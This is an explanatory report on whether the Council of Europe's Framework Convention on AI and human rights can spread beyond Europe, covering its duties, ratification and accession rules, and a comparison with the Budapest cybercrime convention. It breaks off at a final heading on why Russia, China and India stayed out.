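# Can the Council of Europe's AI treaty spread beyond Europe?

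## What is the Council of Europe's AI treaty?

The AI Convention is an international treaty about how governments control the use of artificial intelligence. Its full title is the "Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights ...". A framework convention sets general duties and leaves the detail for later. Governments that join agree to keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, from design to retirement. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states, drew up the treaty, but countries on other continents can also join, most of them by invitation. It is the only binding international treaty on AI, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). It is not yet in force. In October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories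 but only one ratification, by the European Union (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

### The Council of Europe and the European Union

The Council of Europe was founded in 1949, when Western European governments wanted to promote cooperation and strengthen democracy after the defeat of Nazi Germany. It is based in Strasbourg and has 46 member states. Any European state can join if it accepts the rule of law and guarantees human rights to everyone under its jurisdiction, according to Natural Resources Canada's *Council of Europe (CoE)*. Russia was a member until 16 March 2022, when its membership ended because of its invasion of Ukraine, Radio Moldova reports.

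The European Union is a separate organisation with 27 members, all of which also belong to the Council of Europe. The Council of Europe is easily confused with the European Council, an EU institution in which national leaders set the Union's political direction. According to a Council of Europe guide, each organisation has its own assembly and court. The Council of Europe's court, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, has the final say on the European Convention on Human Rights, while the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg handles EU law.

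The two also make law differently. The EU legislates, and its AI Act of 2024 applies in all 27 member countries even if a government objects. The Council of Europe writes treaties, and each government decides whether to join. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer published before drafting began, pointed out that even a state that voted for an AI treaty there would have no duty to adopt it.

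The EU can join the AI Convention alongside its member states, and it has considerable influence on the project. Rotenberg (2025), in *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, compared the EU and the Council of Europe to a binary star system, because each influences the other even when the EU tries to lead. Rotenberg runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of policy experts, and took part in drafting the convention.

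### How a country becomes a party

The terms of treaty law are easiest to understand by following one country. Suppose that Tarvia, an invented state outside Europe, sends delegates to the talks on the AI Convention. When the talks end, the Committee of Ministers, made up of the foreign ministers of the 46 member states, adopts the text, and its wording becomes final.

Tarvia's foreign minister now signs the treaty. **Signature** shows that Tarvia intends to join, but does not yet bind it to the treaty's duties. According to the Council of Europe's glossary of treaty terms, however, Tarvia must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it first makes clear that it no longer intends to join. The Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009) says that governments may ratify at any time after signing, and some states sign and ratify on the same day.

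**Ratification** is the act by which Tarvia agrees to be bound by the treaty. In most countries parliament votes first. The head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister must then sign a formal document, which the government sends to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe.

Even then, Tarvia may have to wait for other states to ratify. The AI Convention binds no one until its **entry into force**, which requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. If Tarvia's ratification is the fifth and arrives on 10 March, the three-month waiting period ends on 10 June and the treaty takes effect on the first day of the following month, 1 July. From that day Tarvia is a **party**. For a state that ratifies later, the same three-month period runs from its own ratification.

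If Tarvia had not taken part in the talks, it could not sign the AI Convention. It would have to join by **accession**, which has the same legal effect as ratification but requires no earlier signature. A state can accede only after the treaty has entered into force and only if the Committee of Ministers has invited it.

The parties might later want detailed rules on a specific topic, such as AI in policing. They could write a **protocol**, which is a further treaty attached to the first. A protocol binds only the parties that accept it, so Tarvia would decide separately whether to do so. Tarvia could also leave the AI Convention with a little over three months' notice.

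### Who negotiated the text

The push for the treaty came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members come from the 46 national parliaments. The Assembly called for a binding legal instrument on AI and already had in mind a convention "open also to non-member States". In 2019 the Council of Europe set up an expert committee to study whether such a treaty was feasible. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 to draft and negotiate the treaty, according to a Council of Europe brochure. It settled the text in March 2024, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*.

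All 46 member states and the European Union took part in negotiating the treaty, along with eleven other states. Seven were from the Americas (Canada, the United States, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the other four were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The Committee of Ministers had allowed "interested non-European States sharing the values and aims of the Council of Europe" to join, according to the explanatory report published with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024). The report also lists 68 representatives of civil society and industry among the observers. It comments on each article to help readers understand the treaty, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

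The Committee of Ministers adopted the AI Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024. The treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, Lithuania. The Council of Europe announced ten signatories that day: seven of its member states (Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom), Israel, the United States and the EU.

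The eleven non-member states that helped draft the treaty can sign it without an invitation, but they represent the world unevenly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) names five developing countries that took part, all in Latin America. No African state took part, and neither did China or India.

### What parties must do

The drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, the club of mostly rich economies, so that governments would not have to work with several competing definitions. It covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. National defence lies outside the treaty, and governments have some choice in how they deal with private companies. Within those limits, the Council of Europe (2024) text places these main duties on each party:

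| Subject | Articles | What a party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 4 | Keep AI activities consistent with the human rights obligations the state already has |
| Democratic processes | 5 | Seek to stop the use of AI to undermine elections, courts and the separation of powers, and seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely |
| Transparency and oversight | 8 | Set requirements that suit the context and the risk, including ways to identify AI-generated content |
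| Accountability | 9 | Ensure that those responsible answer for harm to human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| Equality, privacy, reliability | 10–12 | Uphold the ban on discrimination, protect personal data, and promote systems that people can rely on |
| Remedies and safeguards | 14–15 | Give affected people information, a way to complain and procedural protection |
| Risk management | 16 | Identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses call for a ban |
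| Reporting | 24 | Report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that |
| National oversight | 26 | Give one or more independent bodies the power and resources to check compliance |

Suppose Tarvia's welfare office uses software that recommends which benefit claims to refuse. If the software significantly affects claimants' rights, Article 14 requires Tarvia to ensure that the office documents the system, that rejected claimants can learn enough to contest the refusal, and that an authority will hear their complaints. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards, and the explanatory report gives human review of the decision as an example. Article 16 also requires Tarvia to have rules for assessing the risk of wrongful refusals, monitoring the system in use and, where appropriate, testing it before first use.

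The treaty's obligations vary in strength. Most articles require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures that will secure a result, but measures to protect democracy need only "seek to ensure" one. A party must assess whether it needs to ban any uses of AI, but it alone decides which uses are incompatible with human rights or democracy, and it may conclude that none are.

The treaty provides little outside supervision. The parties will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which will receive the reports, recommend interpretations and discuss additions to the treaty. Its recommendations will not be legally binding. If two parties disagree about what the treaty requires, Article 29 requires them to negotiate or find another peaceful means of their choice. The treaty creates no court, and joining it does not bring a non-European party under the European Court of Human Rights.

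### What "framework" means

In 2021, before the form of the treaty was decided, the primer on AI and human rights described two options. An ordinary convention regulates a specific matter through concrete rights and obligations, but according to the primer, it could be too rigid and hold back useful applications. A framework convention sets out broad principles and areas for action, and its members can work out detailed protocols later. However, such treaties typically give states general duties rather than giving people concrete rights.

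The Council of Europe chose the framework, as the phrase "adopt or maintain" shows most clearly. A party may pass new laws or keep existing ones that already meet the treaty's requirements. Tarvia could deal with its welfare software through an AI statute, or through an older law on administrative decisions that doesn't mention AI. Under the explanatory report, parties may also use guidance, internal procedures, court rulings and agreements with industry. Lawyers call this an obligation of result, meaning that the parties must achieve the outcome but may choose how. The drafters wanted each state to apply its existing obligations to a new technology, and did not intend to create any new human rights.

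The treaty builds on each party's prior obligations, so a country with decent human rights law may have to change little to join. That makes joining easier, but it also makes it harder to tell what joining has achieved, because two parties can both comply while offering their citizens quite different protection.

The treaty's details are meant to come in later agreements. Its preamble provides for "further instruments to address specific issues", and the drafters expected any major change to take the form of a protocol. Ordinary amendments suit only small repairs because every party must accept them. Governments took a similar approach to climate change, first agreeing a general UN framework convention and then adding the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrialised countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites the climate convention and the AI Convention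 as examples of this approach. It also reports an argument for it from the researchers Maas and Villalobos, that a separate treaty for each AI problem could leave a "fragmented international legal regime". That argument depends on countries adopting the protocols, since without them a framework contains only general duties.

### A global treaty for states with shared values

The treaty's preamble contains two aims that are in some tension. It declares the need for "a globally applicable legal framework", but it also recognises the value of extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024). Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the organisation's Secretary General, combined the two when the treaty was adopted. In a statement published by the Council of Europe, she called it a "global treaty" and said it answered a need for a standard with support from states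 "in different continents which share the same values".

The phrases are partly compatible. "Globally applicable" may mean only that the rules could work anywhere, and the drafters tried to build on material that most of the world has accepted. The preamble cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the two UN human rights covenants of 1966 alongside the European texts. Human dignity comes first among the treaty's principles, and the explanatory report calls this a sign of the treaty's "global character", on the ground that dignity is universally agreed to be the basis of human rights. The drafters also made a special allowance for federal states, with the stated goal of letting as many countries as possible join.

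Article 5 requires parties to protect judicial independence and the separation of powers, and the explanatory report adds political pluralism and free and fair elections to the things a party may wish to protect. A government that controls its courts and holds no contested elections doesn't have these institutions to protect. In the preamble, the signatories also oppose using AI for arbitrary surveillance and censorship, which some governments consider a normal part of governing. If the parties admit such states, membership will grow, but the democratic duties will mean little in those states. If they exclude them, the treaty can still spread across several continents, but only among democracies, and it will leave out some of the countries where AI matters most.

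The treaty does not define "the same values" or set up a body to judge who holds them, so the question of who shares them will come up each time the existing parties consider whom to invite.

How they will answer is hard to predict from the AI Convention itself, because its Conference of the Parties has never met, no party has filed a report, and no state has acceded. The evidence has to come from older treaties with a similar origin, above all the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the Council of Europe concluded in 2001 to help countries prosecute computer crime and share electronic evidence. It also began as a European project and now has 82 parties around the world. The comparison is limited, because the Budapest Convention gives police and prosecutors a working channel to their counterparts abroad, and the AI Convention so far offers no comparable service.

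## What must happen before other countries can join?

Countries that need an invitation to join the AI Convention must wait until five ratifications bring it into force. These are harder to obtain than they look, because an EU decision keeps the Union's 27 member countries from ratifying on their own. Once the treaty is in force, Article 31 requires every existing party to agree to each invitation.

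### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

As of 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members outside the EU, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and the EU itself.

Most signatories signed early. Ten signed on 5 September 2024, followed by Montenegro that November, Canada and Japan on 11 February 2025, and Liechtenstein, Switzerland and Ukraine by mid-May. In the next thirteen months, only five more states signed: Uruguay (2 September 2025), Bosnia and Herzegovina (9 December 2025), Armenia (27 January 2026), North Macedonia (8 May 2026) and Albania (15 June 2026). No others had signed by late October.

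The only ratification so far is the EU's, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), 20 months after it signed. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed ratification on 3 June 2025. The European Parliament consented on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to its *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The member governments approved it on 21 April. The EU plans to carry out the treaty through its AI Act and other existing laws, so a government that has to write new legislation first could well take longer.

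Some web pages wrongly report that the treaty is already in force. For example, an August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the date of entry into force, after ratifications by the United Kingdom, France and Norway, among others. None of these three countries has ratified the treaty, and France has not signed it. In April 2026 a senior Council of Europe official was still urging governments to ratify so that the treaty could take effect soon (Council of Europe, *Draft Meeting Report*, 2026).

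### Which ratifications count

Under Article 30 of the Council of Europe (2024) text, the five ratifications must come from "signatories, including at least three member States of the Council of Europe". The EU is a signatory but not a member state, so its ratification counts toward the five but not the three. Of the four still needed, at least three must come from member states. The fourth can come from any signatory, such as Canada or Japan.

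The AI Convention allows any of the Council of Europe's 46 members to supply the three missing ratifications, but none of the 27 that belong to the EU has signed. The obstacle is the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), in which the ministers of the 27 governments approved the EU's ratification and concluded that "only the Union should become a party".

Their reason is a rule in the EU's own treaties. The Union alone may conclude an international agreement if that agreement could affect common EU rules or change their scope. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) applied the rule to the AI Convention in three steps:

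1. The AI Act already sets uniform rules for AI systems across the EU.
2. The AI Convention covers much the same ground. Both apply to public bodies and private companies, both make exceptions for national security, defence and research, and both require risk management and transparency.
3. A treaty that overlaps so far with the AI Act could affect its rules, so the power to join belongs to the Union.

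Not every government was content with this. In August 2024, 24 of the 27 member states voted in favour of signing and three abstained, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). Portugal added a statement disputing the legal reasoning. It argued that national security remains each government's own responsibility under EU law, and that the AI Convention does not exempt national security completely, because a party's security work with AI must still respect human rights law and democratic institutions. Portugal therefore held that the EU shares authority over some of the treaty's subject matter with its members. It did not ask to join separately, but it wanted the EU to have 27 votes among the parties, one for each member state.

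Under the decision of April 2026, if the EU fails to obtain 27 votes, the Commission should propose that member states join alongside the Union. That could eventually add up to 27 parties, but too late to help the treaty enter into force under Article 30. The parties will settle their voting rules only after the treaty has entered into force, so the fallback can't apply before then.

Unless the EU changes its position, all three ratifications must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the Union. Fifteen of the 19 have signed; Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not. A country's size makes no difference, so Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino would satisfy the requirement as well as Norway, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

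### Progress towards ratification

None of the fifteen, which include Norway, Switzerland, the United Kingdom, Ukraine, Moldova, Montenegro and Iceland, had ratified by 23 October 2026. Japan had not ratified either. Its ratification would count towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members.

The clearest sign of movement came at a meeting in Strasbourg in April 2026, where the representatives of Moldova, Canada and Israel reported efforts to speed up ratification and adapt their domestic rules, according to the Council of Europe. They gave no dates. The meeting was held by the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies, which began work that January and looks after the treaty until the Conference of the Parties exists, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*.

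The minutes contain no such report from the other seven governments. That is weak evidence of delay, since a ministry can prepare a bill without announcing it in Strasbourg. When they signed, Norway and Ukraine each declared how they will deal with private companies, which every state must do by the time it ratifies. The Strasbourg committee has a Swiss vice-chairperson and a British bureau member, so both governments are still involved in its work. These declarations and posts don't show much about when a parliament will vote.

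Suppose that Moldova, Canada and Israel all succeed. The treaty would then have four ratifications, which looks like one short of the target. In fact it would need two more, because Moldova is the only Council of Europe member among the four:

| Ratification | Counts towards the five | Counts towards the three |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (May 2026) | Yes | No |
| Moldova (if it ratifies) | Yes | Yes |
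| Canada (if it ratifies) | Yes | No |
| Israel (if it ratifies) | Yes | No |
| Two more Council of Europe members | Yes | Yes |

The treaty could enter into force in 2027, but only if at least two European governments beyond those that reported progress in April also ratify it. Lack of publicity is probably not holding them back. Before the April meeting, the Council of Europe's staff and the outgoing drafting committee had concentrated on promoting the treaty, with nearly a hundred activities, but only the EU ratified it in 2025 and the first ten months of 2026.

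### Who can sign today and who must wait

The treaty divides the world's governments according to whether they belong to the Council of Europe or took part in the negotiations:

| Group | Signed | Not signed | How they can join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members outside the EU (19) | 15 | Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia, Türkiye | Sign and ratify at any time |
| EU member states (27) | None | All 27 | The treaty allows it, but the EU's decision does not |
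| Non-member states that negotiated (11) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, Holy See, Mexico, Peru | Sign and ratify at any time |
| All other states | None | Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Kenya, South Korea and others | Accede by invitation, once the treaty is in force |

A country outside the Council of Europe can sign the treaty now, without anyone's permission, if it took part in the drafting, as Peru and Australia did. Others, including Chile and New Zealand, must wait until every party consents. A country's human rights record and the size of its AI industry have little bearing on which rule applies. Russia must also wait, because its membership of the Council of Europe ended before the drafting began in June 2022.

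States that negotiated keep this advantage after the treaty enters into force. If Mexico decides to join in 2030, it can still sign and ratify, and no party can stop it. If it ratifies earlier, it can help bring the treaty into force, which an acceding state cannot do because accession is possible only after entry into force.

The Council of Europe can offer the remaining countries little more than observer status. Egypt and South Korea both asked for that status in the Strasbourg committee in 2026, and at the April meeting their representatives called the treaty a valuable international reference. Neither country can join the treaty yet. Egypt would test what the parties mean by "the same values" more than South Korea would.

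### How an invitation works

Once the treaty is in force, a state such as Kenya, which did not negotiate, can ask to accede. The Treaty Office, which administers the organisation's treaties, set out the procedure in a guide for governments, Council of Europe (2025):

1. **Request.** Kenya's foreign minister, or a diplomat acting on the government's instructions, writes to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The Committee of Ministers could also invite Kenya on its own initiative, but by custom the state asks first.
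2. **Consultation.** The Secretariat asks all 46 member states for their views, whether or not they are parties to the treaty. It also asks the parties that are not members.
3. **Consent.** Every party must agree to the invitation.
4. **Decision.** A group of diplomats who handle legal cooperation for the Committee of Ministers examines the request, and then the Committee itself decides. It needs a two-thirds majority, and every member of the Committee whose state is a party must vote in favour.
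5. **Invitation.** The Secretariat notifies Kenya, which has five years to use the invitation. The Committee introduced this limit in 2013.
6. **Deposit.** Kenya completes its own approval procedure and delivers a formal document, the instrument of accession, to Strasbourg. A courier can bring it if Kenya can't send a representative.
7. **Membership.** Kenya becomes a party after the same waiting period as a state that ratifies.

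By the time Kenya deposits its formal document for joining the treaty, it must declare how it will deal with private companies, though it may amend that declaration later. The treaty allows only one reservation (a formal exception to a state's duties), which is for federal states whose central government can't impose the treaty's rules on their regions. A state cannot add this reservation after the deposit.

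If Kenya joined, it would also have to help pay for the Conference of the Parties. Council of Europe members pay through the organisation's ordinary budget, while non-members such as Kenya each pay their own contribution. The treaty doesn't set the amount, which the Committee of Ministers and the non-member decide together. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe stated only that non-members should contribute "in a fair manner". Canada and Japan would have to pay on the same basis, although they don't need an invitation to join.

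### Who could block whom

Any party can block a state that needs an invitation from joining. Article 31 lists no grounds for refusal, does not require the party to give reasons and provides no appeal.

A party to the treaty can have more power over who joins than a Council of Europe member that is not a party. Suppose the first five parties are the EU, Moldova, Norway, Switzerland and Canada, and Kenya asks to join. All five must consent, and Moldova, Norway and Switzerland must also vote for the invitation in the Committee of Ministers. Canada has no seat there, but it can still stop Kenya by withholding its consent. Germany has a seat and a vote but is not a party, so it can't block Kenya alone. If all 46 governments vote, Kenya needs 31 votes, so Germany would have to find 15 allies to defeat the invitation.

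This arrangement gives governments a reason to ratify early. Each new party can veto every later accession, while a government that stays outside has at most a vote. If the United States ratified, for example, it could block China but not Mexico or Australia.

Article 37 of the Budapest Convention sets almost the same rule. It also requires the unanimous consent of the existing parties, the same majority in the Committee of Ministers, and the votes of all parties with a seat there. But Article 37 refers to "Contracting States", while the AI Convention refers to "Parties", a term that includes the EU. The EU therefore has its own veto over new members of the AI Convention.

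The Budapest Convention has spread beyond Europe even though existing parties must agree unanimously to admit new ones. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) lists 82 parties and 13 outstanding invitations as of 2 June 2026. Benin, Ecuador, Fiji, Rwanda and Tunisia joined recently, and dozens of existing parties could have vetoed each of them. These figures leave out any governments that never applied because they expected a refusal. Parties may also be less willing to admit a repressive government to a treaty on democracy and human rights, since that is more embarrassing than exchanging evidence with its police. Still, the unanimity rule in Article 31 of the AI Convention is not in itself a reason to expect that treaty to remain small.

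### The EU's claim to 27 votes

The treaty does not set how many votes each party will have in the Conference of the Parties. The parties must adopt rules of procedure within twelve months of entry into force, and the EU intends to ask for 27 votes. If it gets them, it will hold a majority in the early meetings. With four other parties holding one vote each, the EU would have 27 votes out of 31. Even if all 21 signatories ratified, it would have 27 out of 47. It would keep its majority until there were 27 other parties.

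How much that matters depends on the same rules of procedure, which could require consensus instead of a majority for important decisions. The parties must adopt those rules by consensus, which the explanatory report defines as the absence of sustained objection, so any founding party could resist the EU's claim.

Refusing the EU its 27 votes might not achieve much, however, because the EU's fallback is for its member states to join separately, which may add 27 more governments to the treaty. France pressed for this in 2024. The European Commission had promised only to consider "other appropriate courses of action" if it did not get the votes. France replied that the Commission would then have to propose separate membership for the member states, or France would reconsider its position. The Commission included the fallback in its proposal the following year.

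Whether the EU gets its 27 votes in the Conference would also affect countries waiting for an invitation. The votes would give the EU no extra power over accession, because Article 31 requires each party's consent and the EU is one party. If the member states joined separately instead, each would have its own veto, and Kenya would need the consent of up to 27 more governments. With the EU as the only party, a single reluctant government would probably have to persuade others before the EU refused. A country hoping to join therefore has some reason to want the EU to get its 27 votes, even though the EU might then outvote everyone else in the Conference.

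### When could Kenya be bound?

If the last ratification the treaty needs arrived on 10 March 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 1 July 2027, by the same count as in Tarvia's case.

The treaty sets no deadline for the consultation or the Committee's decision, so the rest of the timetable depends on assumptions. The middle column below allows about six months for Kenya's request and a year for approval in Nairobi:

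| Step | Fastest the rules allow | Moderate pace | Slowest under the same invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty enters into force | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Committee of Ministers invites Kenya | July 2027 | 15 January 2028 | 15 January 2028 |
| Kenya deposits its accession | July 2027 | 10 January 2029 | 10 January 2033 |
| Kenya becomes a party | 1 November 2027 | 1 May 2029 | 1 May 2033 |

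The fastest case is close to impossible because the parties, the Committee and the Kenyan authorities would all have to finish their work within one month. The slowest case is legally possible, since Kenya could wait almost until the invitation expires.

The final waiting period is the only predictable part of the timetable, and the Budapest Convention uses the same calculation. Rwanda deposited its accession to that treaty on 10 January 2025 and became a party on 1 May. Papua New Guinea deposited its accession on 6 May 2026 and became a party on 1 September.

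A delay to the fifth ratification would push back the dates in all three cases. If it came a year later, on 10 March 2028, then at the moderate pace Kenya would become a party on 1 May 2030, and its first report to the other parties would be due by 1 May 2032.

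## How did the Budapest Convention on cybercrime reach 82 countries?

The Budapest Convention spread slowly at first, mostly within Europe. It opened for signature on 23 November 2001, and no country joined by invitation for eleven years. Papua New Guinea became the 82nd party on 6 May 2026, and two more countries had joined by mid-October.

### A European start

The Council of Europe decided in 1997 to negotiate a cybercrime treaty, according to *Milestones*, its timeline of the treaty's history. Canada, Japan, South Africa and the United States helped draft the treaty, and all four signed it the day it opened for signature.

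The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Cybercrime* shows that small countries ratified first. Albania, Croatia, Estonia, Hungary and Lithuania were the first five, and their ratifications brought the treaty into force on 1 July 2004. None of them belonged to the EU when it ratified. France followed in 2006, Germany in 2009, the United Kingdom in 2011 and Sweden in 2021. Ireland, which signed in 2002, is the only one of the Council of Europe's 46 members that has not ratified.

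The AI Convention is being ratified more slowly than the Budapest Convention was. It had one ratification in late October 2026, about 25 months after it opened for signature. The Budapest Convention had four after the same length of time, all from Council of Europe members.

Three of the four non-European countries that helped draft the Budapest Convention have ratified it. The United States ratified in September 2006 and became the first party from outside the Council of Europe. Japan followed in 2012 and Canada in 2015, almost 14 years after signing. South Africa still hasn't ratified. Canada and Japan have also signed the AI Convention, but their slow ratification of the Budapest Convention is a reason not to expect quick ratification from either.

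Australia was the first country to accede by invitation, in November 2012. The Dominican Republic and Mauritius followed in 2013. On the same schedule, the AI Convention's first invited country would join in 2035. This may well happen sooner, because the Council of Europe now has long experience of bringing in countries from other continents. Still, a lack of such members in the first few years would not show that the convention had failed.

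The table counts each country from the day it delivered its ratification or accession, which is also how the Council of Europe counts parties:

| Date | Parties | Council of Europe members | Other states | Events since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2004 | 8 | 8 | 0 | Treaty enters into force |
| End of 2006 | 18 | 17 | 1 | United States ratifies |
| End of 2010 | 30 | 29 | 1 | Germany and Spain ratify |
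| End of 2015 | 47 | 39 | 8 | First accessions by invitation |
| End of 2018 | 62 | 43 | 19 | Eleven non-members join in three years |
| End of 2021 | 66 | 45 | 21 | Sweden is the last European state to join |
| End of 2023 | 69 | 45 | 24 | Brazil, Nigeria and Cameroon accede |
| End of 2024 | 77 | 45 | 32 | Eight accessions in one year |
| End of 2025 | 81 | 45 | 36 | New Zealand and three others accede |
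| 6 May 2026 | 82 | 45 | 37 | Papua New Guinea accedes |
| 14 October 2026 | 84 | 45 | 39 | Seychelles and Kazakhstan accede |

### Where the other 37 came from

By May 2026 the treaty had 45 parties from the Council of Europe and 37 from elsewhere. Only three of the 37 (the United States, Japan and Canada) had negotiated the text. The other 34 accepted a treaty that they had not helped to write. They arrived in regional waves:

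| Region | 2001–2010 | 2011–2015 | 2016–2020 | January 2021 to November 2023 | December 2023 to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 1 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 13 |
| Africa | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Asia | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Oceania | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| All | 1 | 7 | 13 | 2 | 14 | 37 |

Six of the 13 countries that acceded between 2016 and 2020 were in Latin America, more than in any other region. They included Chile, Argentina, Peru and Colombia. After that, Africa and the Pacific became the main sources of new parties. Asia has contributed the fewest parties. Only Japan, Sri Lanka, Israel and the Philippines were parties before Kazakhstan acceded in October 2026.

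Several countries that joined recently are very small. Grenada, Kiribati, São Tomé and Príncipe, and Vanuatu all joined in 2024 or 2025, and each counts as one party, just as Brazil does. Their membership matters to an investigator whose evidence or suspect is there, but it adds little to the share of the world's people or internet traffic that the treaty covers.

### Has the pace really increased?

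Fourteen countries acceded to the convention in the 29 months between December 2023 and May 2026. Seven were African (Cameroon, Tunisia, Sierra Leone, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Rwanda, and São Tomé and Príncipe) and five were from the Pacific (Fiji, Kiribati, Vanuatu, New Zealand, and Papua New Guinea). The other two were Grenada and Ecuador. The previous fourteen countries from outside the Council of Europe had joined over a period of six years.

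This surge partly made up for a lull between January 2019 and November 2023, when only four non-members joined. The countries that joined in the surge had also already been invited, and fewer invited countries now remain. The Council of Europe counted 10 invited states in October 2021. By March 2024 there were 21, according to Digital Watch's *Tunisia becomes the 70th party to Convention on Cybercrime* (2024). The number fell to 13 by June 2026, and to 11 after Seychelles and Kazakhstan acceded.

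The combined number of parties, signatories and invited states rose from 78 in October 2021 to 93 in March 2024, but only to 97 by October 2026. Most of the recent growth in the number of parties has therefore come from governments that finished a process they had already begun.

Antigua and Barbuda and Malaysia received the most recent invitations on 24 September 2025 (Council of Europe, *Antigua and Barbuda and Malaysia have been invited to accede*, 2025). No new country had appeared on the list of invited states by mid-October 2026. The UN Cybercrime Convention opened for signature a month after those invitations, but the timing alone doesn't show that it caused the pause. Unless the parties invite more countries, new accessions will probably slow.

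### Countries invited but not yet in

In June 2026 the Council of Europe listed the deadlines for using each invitation. Leaving out the two countries that have since joined, they were:

| Country | Invitation valid until |
|---|---|
| Trinidad and Tobago | October 2026 |
| Guatemala | April 2027 |
| Timor-Leste | October 2027 |
| South Korea, Uruguay | February 2028 |
| Mozambique | February 2029 |
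| Kenya, Malawi | October 2029 |
| Antigua and Barbuda, Malaysia | September 2030 |
| Mexico | No date given |

Mexico's invitation presumably dates from before the Committee of Ministers introduced the five-year limit in 2013. If so, Mexico has left it unused for more than a decade. Trinidad and Tobago's invitation was due to expire in October 2026, but the Council of Europe's web page *The Convention on Cybercrime (Budapest Convention, ETS No. 185) and its Protocols* still listed the country after Kazakhstan's accession that month.

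Some invitations appear to lapse. When the treaty had 76 parties, the Council of Europe listed Burkina Faso and Niger among the invited states. Neither is now a party or an invited state.

The existing parties do not seem to have used their vetoes to keep out undemocratic governments. They admitted Cameroon, Rwanda and Kazakhstan, whose presidents face little real competition in elections. The requirement for unanimous consent has not limited the Budapest Convention to countries with shared values, though the parties to the AI Convention may be stricter.

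### How Papua New Guinea joined

Papua New Guinea moved to join the Budapest Convention after a riot on 10 January 2024. Steven Matainaho, the senior official in the country's communications department, said false information on social media had made the unrest worse. By his account, the cabinet then told officials to take immediate steps to join a cybercrime convention, and on 30 January the State Solicitor gave legal clearance for the Budapest Convention (PNG Haus Bung, 2024).

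The treaty was at most an indirect answer to the unrest, since it does not criminalise spreading false information. It covers acts such as hacking and computer fraud, and electronic evidence of any crime. But the unrest gave ministers a reason to prioritise the treaty.

A country normally needs a law, or at least a draft, before its foreign minister writes to Strasbourg to apply. The Council of Europe explains in its leaflet *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) that the draft should indicate that the country already carries out the treaty or is likely to. The parties can therefore judge an applicant by its legislation as well as its promises. The parties to the AI Convention could adopt the same custom, but they would learn less from a draft law because that treaty lets each country choose how to carry it out.

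Papua New Guinea sent its request in June 2024. The Council of Europe announced invitations to Papua New Guinea, Kenya and Malawi on 9 October. In December, Papua New Guinea sent observers for the first time to a meeting of the Cybercrime Convention Committee, in which the parties oversee the treaty.

Approval at home came next and took 19 months from the invitation. Papua New Guinea acceded on 6 May 2026, and the treaty took effect there on 1 September, as the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) had announced. The whole process, from request to entry into force, took about 27 months. In *Papua New Guinea Accedes to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), the country's Ministry of Information and Communications Technology called the treaty the "principal global legal framework" for cooperation on cybercrime.

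Other cases also suggest that most of the delay occurs within the joining country. Vanuatu asked to join on 29 September 2021 and was invited within ten weeks, according to CERT Vanuatu's *Vanuatu deposits instrument for accession to the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2025). Its parliament did not approve the treaty until November 2024, and the country acceded in June 2025. The Committee of Ministers invited Seychelles on 18 June 2025, and its National Assembly unanimously approved accession in July 2026, according to Seychelles Nation's *Assembly approves accession to Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Seychelles acceded that September, 15 months after its invitation and faster than Vanuatu.

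Kenya was invited to join on the same day as Papua New Guinea but still has not joined. The moderate timetable given earlier for Kenya's accession to the AI Convention allowed one year for approval in Nairobi. Kenya has already spent more than two years on the Budapest Convention, so one year looks optimistic.

### Why Russia, China and India stayed out

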